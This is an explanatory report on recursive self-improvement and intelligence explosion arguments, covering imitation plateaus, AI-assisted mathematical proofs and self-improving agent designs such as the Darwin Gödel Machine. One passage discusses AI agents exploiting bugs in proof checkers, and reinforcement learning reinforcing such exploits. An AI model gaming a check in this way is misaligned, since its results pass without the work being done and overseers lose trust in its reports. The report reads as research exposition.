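# AI-designed intelligence augmentation and recursive self-improvement

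## What intelligence augmentation and recursive self-improvement mean

Intelligence augmentation is any change that raises the problem-solving ability of a mind, human or artificial. Examples would include a drug that sharpens memory and a better way of training a computer model. This report calls augmentation of a person's mind human enhancement. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which artificial intelligence improves artificial intelligence, and the improved system then does the next round of improving. People may do most of the work, or none of it. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether each gain in intelligence would make the next one easier to find. If so, the process could speed up and take machines far past human ability in a short time.

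### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would be better than people at designing machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

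The definition does imply a better designer, but an intelligence explosion requires repeated improvement. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument leaves this iteration unstated, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on. Good gave no reason why the second improvement should be as large as the first, or as quick to find. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied a premise that would fill this gap. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports it as the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. If the thesis holds, superintelligence follows by induction. Without it, the gains may shrink towards nothing. J. S. Hall questions an even earlier step,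 suggesting that people might build an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind might do the same, though neither could improve itself without limit.

Good considered some objections. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody needs a machine with human intelligence, since having children is an easier and more common way to make human brains. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary intellect were possible, then one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

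Good's text is more guarded than the usual quotation suggests. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and Yampolskiy's quotation of the passage stops just before that condition. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He came closer in predicting its form, a very large artificial neural network that would be fluent in language and learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement.

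### Amplifiers, augmentation and seed AI

The wish to amplify intellect predates Good's paper. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) started from an analogy with muscle. He observed that a modern workman has about a thousand horsepower at his disposal, though his own body supplies only a tenth of one. The same ratio applied to an ordinary IQ would give an IQ of a million. Ashby held that producing ideas is easy, since any random source will do it, and that intelligence lies in selecting the right one. Selection can grow in stages. A man who chooses between the only two plumbers he knows makes a one-bit choice. His secretary then picks that plumber's number out of a directory of 50,000, a 15.6-bit choice. A designer can likewise choose a device that does far more selecting than the designer did, so a machine can outdo its maker. The scheme is not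 recursive, though, because the human builds the machine and the machine works on the problem the human gave it.

The engineer Douglas Engelbart described a loop in which enhancing people's abilities helps them make further enhancements. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) listed four means of helping people understand and solve complex problems: artifacts, language, methods of work, and training. His research strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to pursue later ones. He therefore proposed starting with computer programming, the skill on which further tools would depend. The improvement comes from screens, notations and habits, and the brain itself stays the same.

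Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, defined a "seed AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. He expected a single such system to become superintelligent extremely fast, and thought this was both the most likely course of events and the most dangerous one to ignore.

### What present AI systems consist of

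Developers did not build the AI systems of the 2020s as seed AIs, and a few terms help explain where these systems can be improved. Each system is built around a model, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large language model, the type used in chatbots, is first trained on huge amounts of text, and its target is the next word or piece of a word.

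Reinforcement learning uses a score in place of a target. The model attempts a task such as a programming problem, a test or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running the model after training, when its weights stay fixed. Each answer uses some computing power. An agent is a model plus ordinary software that passes the model its instructions, carries out its commands in tools such as a code editor, returns the results and stores notes between steps.

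People or AI models can improve an AI system without changing its weights, by rewriting the surrounding software or allowing more computing power at inference. Changing the weights takes more training, which for the largest models can occupy whole computing clusters for months.

### Five notions that people run together

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term RSI and say that writers have used it inconsistently ever since. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to one that has fully automated the process. Yampolskiy's definition is strict in a different way, requiring that a system become better at improving itself and that its gains grow over time. Ord uses the term most broadly, including cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases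 where the gains soon fade. The broad sense is more useful because it leaves open whether the process will become fully automated and whether the gains will grow, which only evidence can settle. Writers who use it need other terms for the stronger claims.

| Notion | Meaning | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance in AI research | AI does part of the work of designing, building and testing AI | A real contribution to that work |
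| Full automation of AI research | AI does all of that work | No step needs a human |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round | The new system helps to build its successor |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up with human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed | The pace rises without more people or chips |
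| Intelligence explosion | An AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less | The calendar |

Reaching one row of the table does not guarantee reaching the next. When AI drafts code and runs experiments, people may still decide which experiments are worth running. Even if AI could match human researchers at every step for the same cost, which Cunningham and colleagues call automatability, slow adoption or regulation could keep people involved.

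Full automation means that AI does the searching, but the search may still fail, or its results may not help with the next search. For example, an automated laboratory might produce better and better video generators without improving its own research systems. RSI in the broad sense also does not require full automation, since an improved model can help people build its successor.

RSI need not lead to self-sustaining acceleration, though Good assumed it would. Ideas may become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Or a laboratory may keep up its pace only by buying more chips every year, and slow down once the purchases stop growing. For the loop to accelerate by itself, a one per cent gain in AI has to raise the rate of new discoveries by more than one per cent. In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson finds that when sets of tools improve one another,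 the burst of improvement usually runs out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history lasted long enough, and had enough impact, to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

Acceleration can also fall well short of an explosion. If the pace of progress rises by two per cent a year, progress is accelerating, but hardly anyone would notice. The acceleration may also stop when an input that the loop needs runs short. Conversely, progress can be very fast without continuing to accelerate. If automation made a laboratory ten times faster once, and the laboratory then stayed at that speed, it would do ten years' work in one. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. A clearer name for this is "singular growth", after the mathematical singularity. Ord doubts that anyone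 in the field expects it to happen literally.

### Hard cases

A compiler translates human-written code into machine instructions, and it can process its own code. Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler that improves itself by perhaps 20 per cent on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second, and gains nothing after a few more passes. The process is recursive in form, but it involves no AI, and the passes make the compiler faster without adding to the optimising techniques its programmers gave it.

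Chip designers use software that runs on the previous generation of chips. This feedback loop is decades old, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that arguably most technologies have one. The loop is not RSI as long as people do the designing and the software only calculates. Nor has it sustained itself, since steady progress in semiconductors has taken an ever-larger research effort. It would become RSI if an AI system designed the chips on which its successor will train. Yampolskiy adds the sensible restriction that buying more memory of the type it already has does not make a system better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

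Suppose a pharmacologist takes a stimulant that helps her concentrate, uses that concentration to develop a better stimulant, and then takes the new one to work on the next. This loop is human enhancement, not RSI, because no AI improves any AI. In ordinary AI research, the programs improve but the researchers stay unenhanced, so Yampolskiy classes present practice as only "indirect" RSI. The pharmacologist's loop would probably be weak. Each drug acts on the same brain, a second drug may not add to the effect of the first, and trials can take years, which makes the generation time (the time it takes to go once round the loop) long. If an AI system designed the stimulant and she went on to do AI research, the loop would be mixed, with AI raising human ability and people using that ability to improve AI.

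A model that trains on its own outputs is harder to classify. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go without using human games. As Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts, it played itself millions of times and within days could beat the earlier versions that had defeated the world's best players. Each stronger player produced stronger games for the next round of training, forming a feedback loop. But the learning procedure was still the one DeepMind's engineers had written, and the system got better at Go without getting better at designing Go programs. Under Yampolskiy's scheme, this is self-improvement without recursion, because one component does the optimising and another changes. The rules of Go also provided a check on the training by determining who had won. A language model that trains on its own text without such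 a check may entrench its mistakes, but the same procedure can be useful if a test separates good outputs from bad.

AI already writes most of the code in at least one laboratory. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the stage AI had reached as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". According to Scientific American, people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. This is AI assistance, well short of full automation, but it counts as RSI on Ord's definition because each new model helps to write the code for the next. Yet Anthropic wrote in 2026 that nobody had achieved RSI, though it could arrive "before most institutions are prepared" (Der Spiegel, 2026). The disagreement is largely about what the term means. Cunningham and colleagues note that Clark and a co-author reserve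 it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up a project. If coding takes two-fifths of the project's time and AI cuts that to zero, the other three-fifths remain, so the project goes about 1.7 times as fast.

### Cheaper, faster or more intelligent

An AI system can improve by costing less to run, working faster, or solving problems it couldn't solve before. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, measures the first kind of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a basic measure of text prediction.

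Yudkowsky distinguished weak superintelligence, which is human thought running vastly faster, from strong superintelligence, which would surpass humans roughly as humans surpass chimpanzees. Even if a chimpanzee's mind ran a thousand times faster, it would probably never arrive at algebra.

The difference affects how to interpret the evidence, because many recent models of RSI track efficiency. If AI can already do research as well as a person, then doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Ord calls runaway growth of this kind an "efficiency explosion" or, more exactly, a "labour explosion", and says that the intelligence explosion proper still has to be modelled. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Efficiency gains can be converted into intelligence to some extent,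 because a developer who needs only half the computing power for the old model can use the rest for a more ambitious training run. How much intelligence a given efficiency gain would yield is uncertain. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might quickly finish a backlog of routine experiments but still miss an idea that one better researcher would have had.

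## Whether AI would stall near human level, and what could carry it further

Good's argument begins with a machine that already designs machines better than people do, but AI might never get that far. In a human-level plateau, AI reaches roughly human ability and the methods that brought it there take it no further. Large language models give a reason to take this possibility seriously, because they are first trained to predict text that people wrote, and a model that did this perfectly would seem to be no cleverer than those people.

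### The imitation plateau

Vanessa Kosoy works on the mathematics of AI alignment, which means that an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers intend. In an online discussion at the time of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, she described one way AI could stall near human level and called it the "imitation plateau".

Her reasoning uses a distinction from learning theory. A learning program picks, from all the hypotheses it can represent, the one that best fits its data. A problem is "realizable" for the program if the truth is among those hypotheses. For example, a program might be able to represent only straight lines. If the data come from a straight line, enough points will lead the program to the right one. If they come from a curve, it will still pick a line, and more data won't make that line correct.

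The world is far from realizable, since it is vastly more complicated than anything a program can represent. A human mind is much simpler, and with enough computing power a program could represent a hypothesis that matches one. So a program that learns well only in the realizable case might fail to make sense of the world directly but still learn to imitate a person, and it would pick up the person's ability to make sense of the world by copying it. Kosoy concluded that AI could come close to human ability before its designers had worked out all the ingredients of human general intelligence. She granted that emulating a whole brain would take a formidable amount of computing, but she had in mind something less demanding, a good-enough imitation of systems that are not too complex.

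Improving such a program makes it imitate people more faithfully but does not take it far beyond them. Kosoy did expect some superhuman performance, because developers could run the imitation faster than a human thinks, remove some of the randomness in human behaviour and choose the starting conditions, in effect simulating a person on a good day. For a while the world would have human-level AI and widespread automation, but AI capabilities would rise little or not at all. Superhuman AI would follow once somebody, perhaps with the help of AI researchers, put together the missing ingredients, possibly with a fast takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability). She agreed in the discussion that the plateau could be rather short.

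How long a stall near human level would last depends largely on spare computing power. Training a model usually takes far more computing than running it, so a developer who can train the first human-level imitator can probably also run it much faster than a person thinks, which would speed up the search for whatever is missing. But Kosoy also gave reasons why imitators might manage ordinary jobs long before AI research. Competent AI researchers are rare, so there are fewer examples to learn from. Imitating a long train of thought may also take more data than imitating a short one, because outside events keep affecting what the person does, and the program needs many examples to average out those effects. This would matter more for research projects, which can run for months, than for the many jobs that consist of short tasks.

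Another participant suggested a shortcut in which near-human imitators would write out their reasoning in full and the next model would train on that better record. Kosoy doubted that this would lead to superintelligence. A program trained on written thoughts learns incidental phrasing along with the steps that advance the work, and a completely different algorithm might produce far better thoughts.

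An online commenter who signs as Eli objected to the whole picture on the grounds that exact imitation is harder than superior skill. Building a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, would be easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. If that holds for research too, a developer would pass human ability in many respects before managing to imitate a scientist perfectly. A plateau remains plausible only if the imitation is rough in the areas that matter most for discovery.

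Training has also changed since GPT-3. Developers now follow imitation with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score instead of a human example. But people have supplied most of the exercises as well as most of the examples, which remains a problem.

### When the human examples run out

Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI, introduced the idea of a "human-quality ceiling" in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The ceiling is roughly the best training data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. A demonstration by a skilled undergraduate lies below the ceiling, and one by a future superintelligence would lie above it.

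Better data has so far brought models closer to this ceiling. Developers filtered out poor text, then began paying for better examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and start-ups such as Mechanize turn complex existing software into exercises. These methods extract skill that people already have, or that is implicit in their work, so an AI that builds better financial models than the bankers has little left to learn from them.

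Above the ceiling, AI has to make the better examples itself, and Forethought thinks it can. A model may produce a better answer when it spends longer on a problem, and developers can then train the next model to give that answer straight away, provided some outside check keeps mistakes out. A model can also set hard problems and check the answers, which is easier than solving them. Both methods use up scarce computing power, so Forethought expects progress to slow as AI passes the ceiling. The slowdown may be small. Data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time, and if progress in those areas has kept its pace, the ceiling cannot matter much.

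### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

A program that only imitates people can outdo the people it learns from. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), by the economist Tom Cunningham, describes several ways this can happen, the simplest of which is averaging. If the right answer is 100 and two people guess 90 and 120, their errors are 10 and 20, but the average of their guesses is off by only 5. A program that has learned the typical answer gets this benefit automatically. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that people share, however. If the guesses are 110 and 120, the average is 115, which is worse than the better guess.

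An imitator can also be a specialist in everything. People tend to write about what they know, so a program that predicts the usual answer will discuss water like a hydrologist, insects like an entomologist and, as Cunningham points out, astrology like an astrologer.

Combining people's knowledge can yield answers that none of them had. In Cunningham's model, a question is a list of features, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its own unknown weight. Suppose, for example, that the features are watering, fertiliser and lime, and their true effects on a field's yield are 5, 2 and 1. Applying a treatment adds its effect to the yield, measured from some baseline, and withholding it subtracts the same amount.

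One grower always waters and limes. She gets 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 with fertiliser and 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 without it, so she knows that fertiliser has an effect of 2 and that water and lime together contribute 6, but not how the 6 divides. Her neighbour always waters and fertilises. He gets 8 with lime and 6 without it, so he knows that lime has an effect of 1 and that the other two contribute 7. Neither has tried watering alone, which would give 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. If they each predict that result by splitting the unknown part evenly, both will be wrong. A program that learns from both sets of records can solve for all three effects.

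| | Watering | Fertiliser | Lime | Forecast for watering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| First grower | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Neighbour | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Program trained on what they saw | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Program trained on all their opinions | 3.25 | 2.75 | 2 | −1.5 |

The last row shows how easily the advantage disappears. Cunningham conjectures that if both growers also write down guesses about fields they have never seen, the program will learn the average of their beliefs. It would then forecast 2.5 for a field without fertiliser, although the first grower has seen that the answer is 4.

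An AI could outperform the average person, the best single person over a range of questions, or, by Cunningham's highest standard, the best person for each question. It could meet that highest standard by combining knowledge or by using what people know but cannot put into words, but not by averaging or specialisation. Most people can recognise a good summary more reliably than they can write one, so a program that learns from their ratings can search for text that rates higher than anything they would have written. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred such summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, though he cautions that the human writers may have had different aims from the raters. In 2023 he could not think of a clear question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

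A program might also come to understand more than the people whose writing it was trained on. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets for years without discovering the laws they follow. If developers trained a program to predict the next entry in his journal, the entry for Mars would depend on where Mars was that night, whatever Brahe believed, so training would favour any part of the program that captured the planet's true motion. Predicting a person's writing can therefore require knowing more than the person did, at least where the writing records something the writer could not explain.

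This shows that no principle rules it out, but actual training may find something shallower. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Cunningham adds that tests made up of direct questions could miss some of a model's knowledge. A model might answer a direct question about where Venus will be as a scientist of the period would, yet give a more accurate position when asked to continue an observer's log.

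### A proof that nobody had written

Reinforcement learning does not need human examples if a program can check the result. AlphaGo Zero showed this in Go, but Go is a small domain with fixed rules. Mathematics is far larger, and since 2026 it has provided the clearest evidence of AI going beyond the human work it learned from.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the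 proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

Few people had expected the proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

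Claude had no known human proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to imitate, but Alpöge guided much of the work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in an easier mathematical setting, then steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says a crucial suggestion near the end came from Claude. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. OpenAI's October 2026 release of hundreds of mathematical results is better evidence of what AI can do with less guidance, since most of them, according to Torres, came from a single prompt.

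Torres also reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This resembles the two growers' records, but on a much larger scale. A model may be superhuman partly in its breadth, because it can combine methods that few people could master in one lifetime.

The proof checker Lean rejects every false step, so a model can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. But even in mathematics, Lean can't settle every question. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is a committee's review of an AI proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. A computer could check whether the proof was valid, but the committee had to judge whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was a bit too weak, so the committee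 had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

The checking software can also be wrong. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, but he has not seen one do so unless asked. A faulty check would matter more during training, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that passes, including exploiting a bug.

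Williams raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that models could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can mark a wedding plan right or wrong. Developers can train on people's ratings instead, but human ability would still limit the models, though less strictly, because raters can recognise work somewhat better than their own but may not reliably judge work that is much better. AI research falls in between. A program can measure within days whether a new training method improves text prediction, while the value of a new line of research may take years to show. The mathematical results are strong evidence against a plateau in fields with good automatic checks, but they leave the question open elsewhere.

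### Whether developers can extend the method

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a general argument that AI would not stop at human level. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An "extendible method" is a method of creating intelligence that people can easily improve, and whose improvement yields more intelligent systems. His argument runs as follows:

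1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method that produces an AI will yield an AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "soon" to mean within decades. Defeaters are things, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research, that keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

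The second and third premises follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Some methods, such as biological reproduction, clearly do not qualify. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation is also doubtful, because past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it more accurate rather than more intelligent. Chalmers thought machine learning would probably qualify, since developers could improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

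Imitation is a form of machine learning, but it resembles emulation in that a better algorithm and more training bring the imitator closer to the people it learns from. Cunningham's mechanisms could take it somewhat further, since an imitator of many people can be steadier and better informed than any one of them. That may be enough. In his sequel to *The Singularity*, a reply to critics, Chalmers explained that this step requires only a small, finite extension, after which the resulting systems can look for new methods of their own. But his AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent human, and an imitator may start near the average. Pooling what many people know could close much of that gap in knowledge but perhaps little of it in originality.

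Chalmers also considered whether human intelligence might be the highest possible, or a local peak with no easy path upwards, or whether people might be unable to create intelligence greater than their own. He found none of these very plausible, and a limit at exactly the human level would be an odd coincidence. Under Kosoy's argument it would not be a coincidence, because an AI trained to imitate humans would stall near their level. This explanation no longer applies once developers train AI on something else, such as the results of games or the output of a proof checker. Such an AI might still stall, but there would be no particular reason for it to do so at human level.

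A teacher in a Berkeley audience once offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody actually expects. Chalmers answered that no simple extension of ordinary teacher training seems likely to yield a superteacher, and that the capacity of pupils' brains would eventually limit the gains. If the pupil is a program, developers can at least enlarge or redesign it, but a program that only imitates its teachers still faces the first difficulty.

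AI built by a method that nobody can extend might still help people find a method they can extend, so Chalmers's argument does not require AI itself to come from an extendible method. He made this point about emulated brains, but it applies equally to imitators.

### Setting the copies to work

The indirect route starts from the secure premise that software is easy to copy. A trained model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, often at speeds faster than human thought.

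The copies must then be able to do useful research on their own cognition or that of humans. Their own would be unusually convenient to study, because a researcher can stop a model, change one part of it and run the same task again. But imitating a person may capture what they know at a given moment and miss how they work out something new over weeks or months. A language model's weights stay fixed while it works, and its notes are a limited substitute for learning. If the copies can't learn from few examples, they will lack the ability that would most help them discover how to do so.

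Forethought thinks that when AI first matches human researchers overall, it will probably be far ahead in numbers, speed and knowledge, but behind in how much it can learn from a little data. Current models understand the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, thanks to millions of human-written tutorials, posts and programs. If AI invents a successor, no such material will exist for it. Adding a few AI-written papers to the training data would not make up for this, so AI could fall back below human level at working with its own invention. Forethought calls the effort needed to overcome this problem a "paradigm tax". Developers could overcome it by having AI write many varied examples, or by finding a training method that needs fewer of them.

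According to Forethought, neither this tax nor the human-quality ceiling would stop progress from accelerating, because each adds a similar handicap to every step. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and the steps still get shorter. Forethought would be surprised if the handicaps more than doubled the length of a software-driven intelligence explosion. This argument assumes that the handicap stays constant. If good examples become harder to make and check as AI moves further from human experience, the three steps might take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long. Each would then take 18 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought also allows that a shortage of data could significantly delay AI from matching human researchers in the first place, since there is plenty of data on coding but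 much less that demonstrates good research judgement.

The copies can also make progress only if there are improvements to find. Human brains show that a system can learn from few examples, but the existence of far better designs is a further assumption. Chalmers thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the possibilities. Even without such designs, the route could get a long way, because a program that learned as efficiently as a person would still have its advantages in speed, number of copies and breadth of knowledge.

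A discovery made on tasks that a computer can check might also help with tasks that it can't. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, mastered both games with the same learning procedure. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Forethought infers that learning methods transfer far better than the networks they produce. Skill at proving theorems may never turn into skill at planning weddings, but if AI developed a learning method while working on mathematics, a system using that method could still learn wedding planning from a few messy experiences, as people do.

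The most doubtful premise is that the copies would make the discovery, since many average researchers may not equal one exceptional one. If each researcher independently had a one-in-a-million chance per year of finding the necessary idea, a million of them would have about a 63 per cent chance between them, but they would have no chance if the idea were beyond every one of them. Copies of one model are also not independent, because they share the same blind spots. Chalmers concluded that speed and numbers alone could come close to superintelligence, but his example was a being that could do in a second what the Manhattan Project, with its hundreds of geniuses, did in five years.

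The best reply is that the copies could be better than average and could keep improving. Developers would copy the best researcher they could make, although, as Kosoy observed, examples of excellent research are scarce. More importantly, a single small improvement can be applied to every copy at once, so the next search begins with a million slightly better researchers. A human profession cannot do this, because each new member has to learn the subject from the beginning. This reply works only if the copies can recognise small improvements. With a quick and reliable test, they could discard nearly everything they tried and keep the occasional gain. For ideas that take years to evaluate, a million copies would mostly add to the backlog of untested proposals.

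## How AI systems can improve AI systems

Researchers, whether human or AI, can progress fastest on the parts of an AI system that they can change and test within hours. Rewriting an agent's instructions takes minutes, while building a chip factory takes years. The table lists six ways AI can improve AI systems, from quickest to slowest. Each time is a rough estimate of how long it takes to make a change and be ready to build on it.

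| What AI changes | Usual test | Time for one round | Does the gain carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software around a model | Run the agent on sample tasks | Minutes to hours | Often, though a new model may not need it |
| Weights of an existing model, by further training | Score the model on problems outside its training set | Hours to weeks | To later versions of that model |
| Training data and environments | Train a small model with and without them | Days to months | Yes, until the exercises become too easy |
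| Training algorithms and architecture | Compare small training runs, then larger ones | Minutes for a tiny model, months for a full one | Yes, if the method works at full size |
| Chip design | Simulate the chip, then make samples | One to three years | Yes, to everything that runs on the chip |
| Chip manufacture | Make chips and count the working ones | Months for a new process step, years for a factory | Yes, to every chip from that process |

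Changes to the software around a model take effect immediately but may not stay useful. For example, a routine that makes a model reread its notes can help if the model loses track of earlier information, but it is of little use once a new model no longer has that problem.

Further training stores its gains in one model's weights, and a larger model trained from scratch does not start with those weights. It can, however, learn from the same training material. AI can help produce this material by filtering text, writing exercises and building environments. Each environment consists of a task and a program that scores attempts at it. Developers can save the text, exercises and environments as files and use them to train later models.

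A better training algorithm makes every later training run cheaper. Ord gives two early examples, a 2016 system that found better ways of adjusting a network's weights and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the main calculation in a neural network. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a much simpler tool called autoresearch. An agent edits the training script of a tiny language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if one measure of performance improves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agent kept about 20 of roughly 700 edits, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent. The edits also worked on a model twice as deep. Developers need to check this because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

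Chips are slower to improve because nobody can patch a finished one. AI can still shorten the design stage, and Google already uses an AI system to arrange components on its TPUs, the chips it designs for AI. Manufacturing also depends on machines and factories. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber expects robots eventually to operate those machines and build more robots. In an interview in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), he called self-improving hardware the ultimate form of scaling towards superintelligence.

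### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber described a far more ambitious design in 2003, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself.

A Gödel machine starts with a program for its ordinary work, a utility function that scores how well things are going, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code and its surroundings. Alongside the ordinary work, a proof searcher goes through possible proofs one by one, looking for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring higher expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine switches. If waiting for a better rewrite would bring higher expected utility, the statement to be proved is false and the search continues.

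The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, so it can improve how it improves itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the design the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement.

Proving that a change to an AI system will improve it is impractical because nobody can write the axioms for a realistic system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool's effect depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, so a seemingly useful tool may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms that predict how a model with billions of weights responds to unfamiliar text. Searching for proofs is also slow, since the number of candidates multiplies with each added line, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies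 that some useful changes may have no proof.

AI's recent success in mathematics helps with searching for proofs, but not with writing the axioms that those proofs would start from. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly in Lean, but nobody can yet write an equally exact statement of the claim that a new tool will make an agent more useful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, replaces proof with testing. It improves a coding agent by changing the software around the model, whose weights stay fixed. The procedure runs as follows:

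1. Start an archive with one simple agent. It has a tool for running commands and a crude editor that can only view or overwrite whole files.
2. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent with a less than perfect score has some chance.
3. Give the log of one of the parent's failed tasks to a separate model, which proposes a general improvement and describes it as a job for a software engineer.
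4. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
5. Test the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Then return to step 2.

DGM weights each agent's chance of being chosen as a parent by 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where s is the agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of its working children. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 20 per cent and has none gets 0.047, so DGM picks it about half as often. Keeping weak agents as possible parents helped, because the best agent's line of descent twice passed through a child that scored lower than its parent.

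Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (repairs to real Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also ran three restricted versions to find out which parts of the design mattered.

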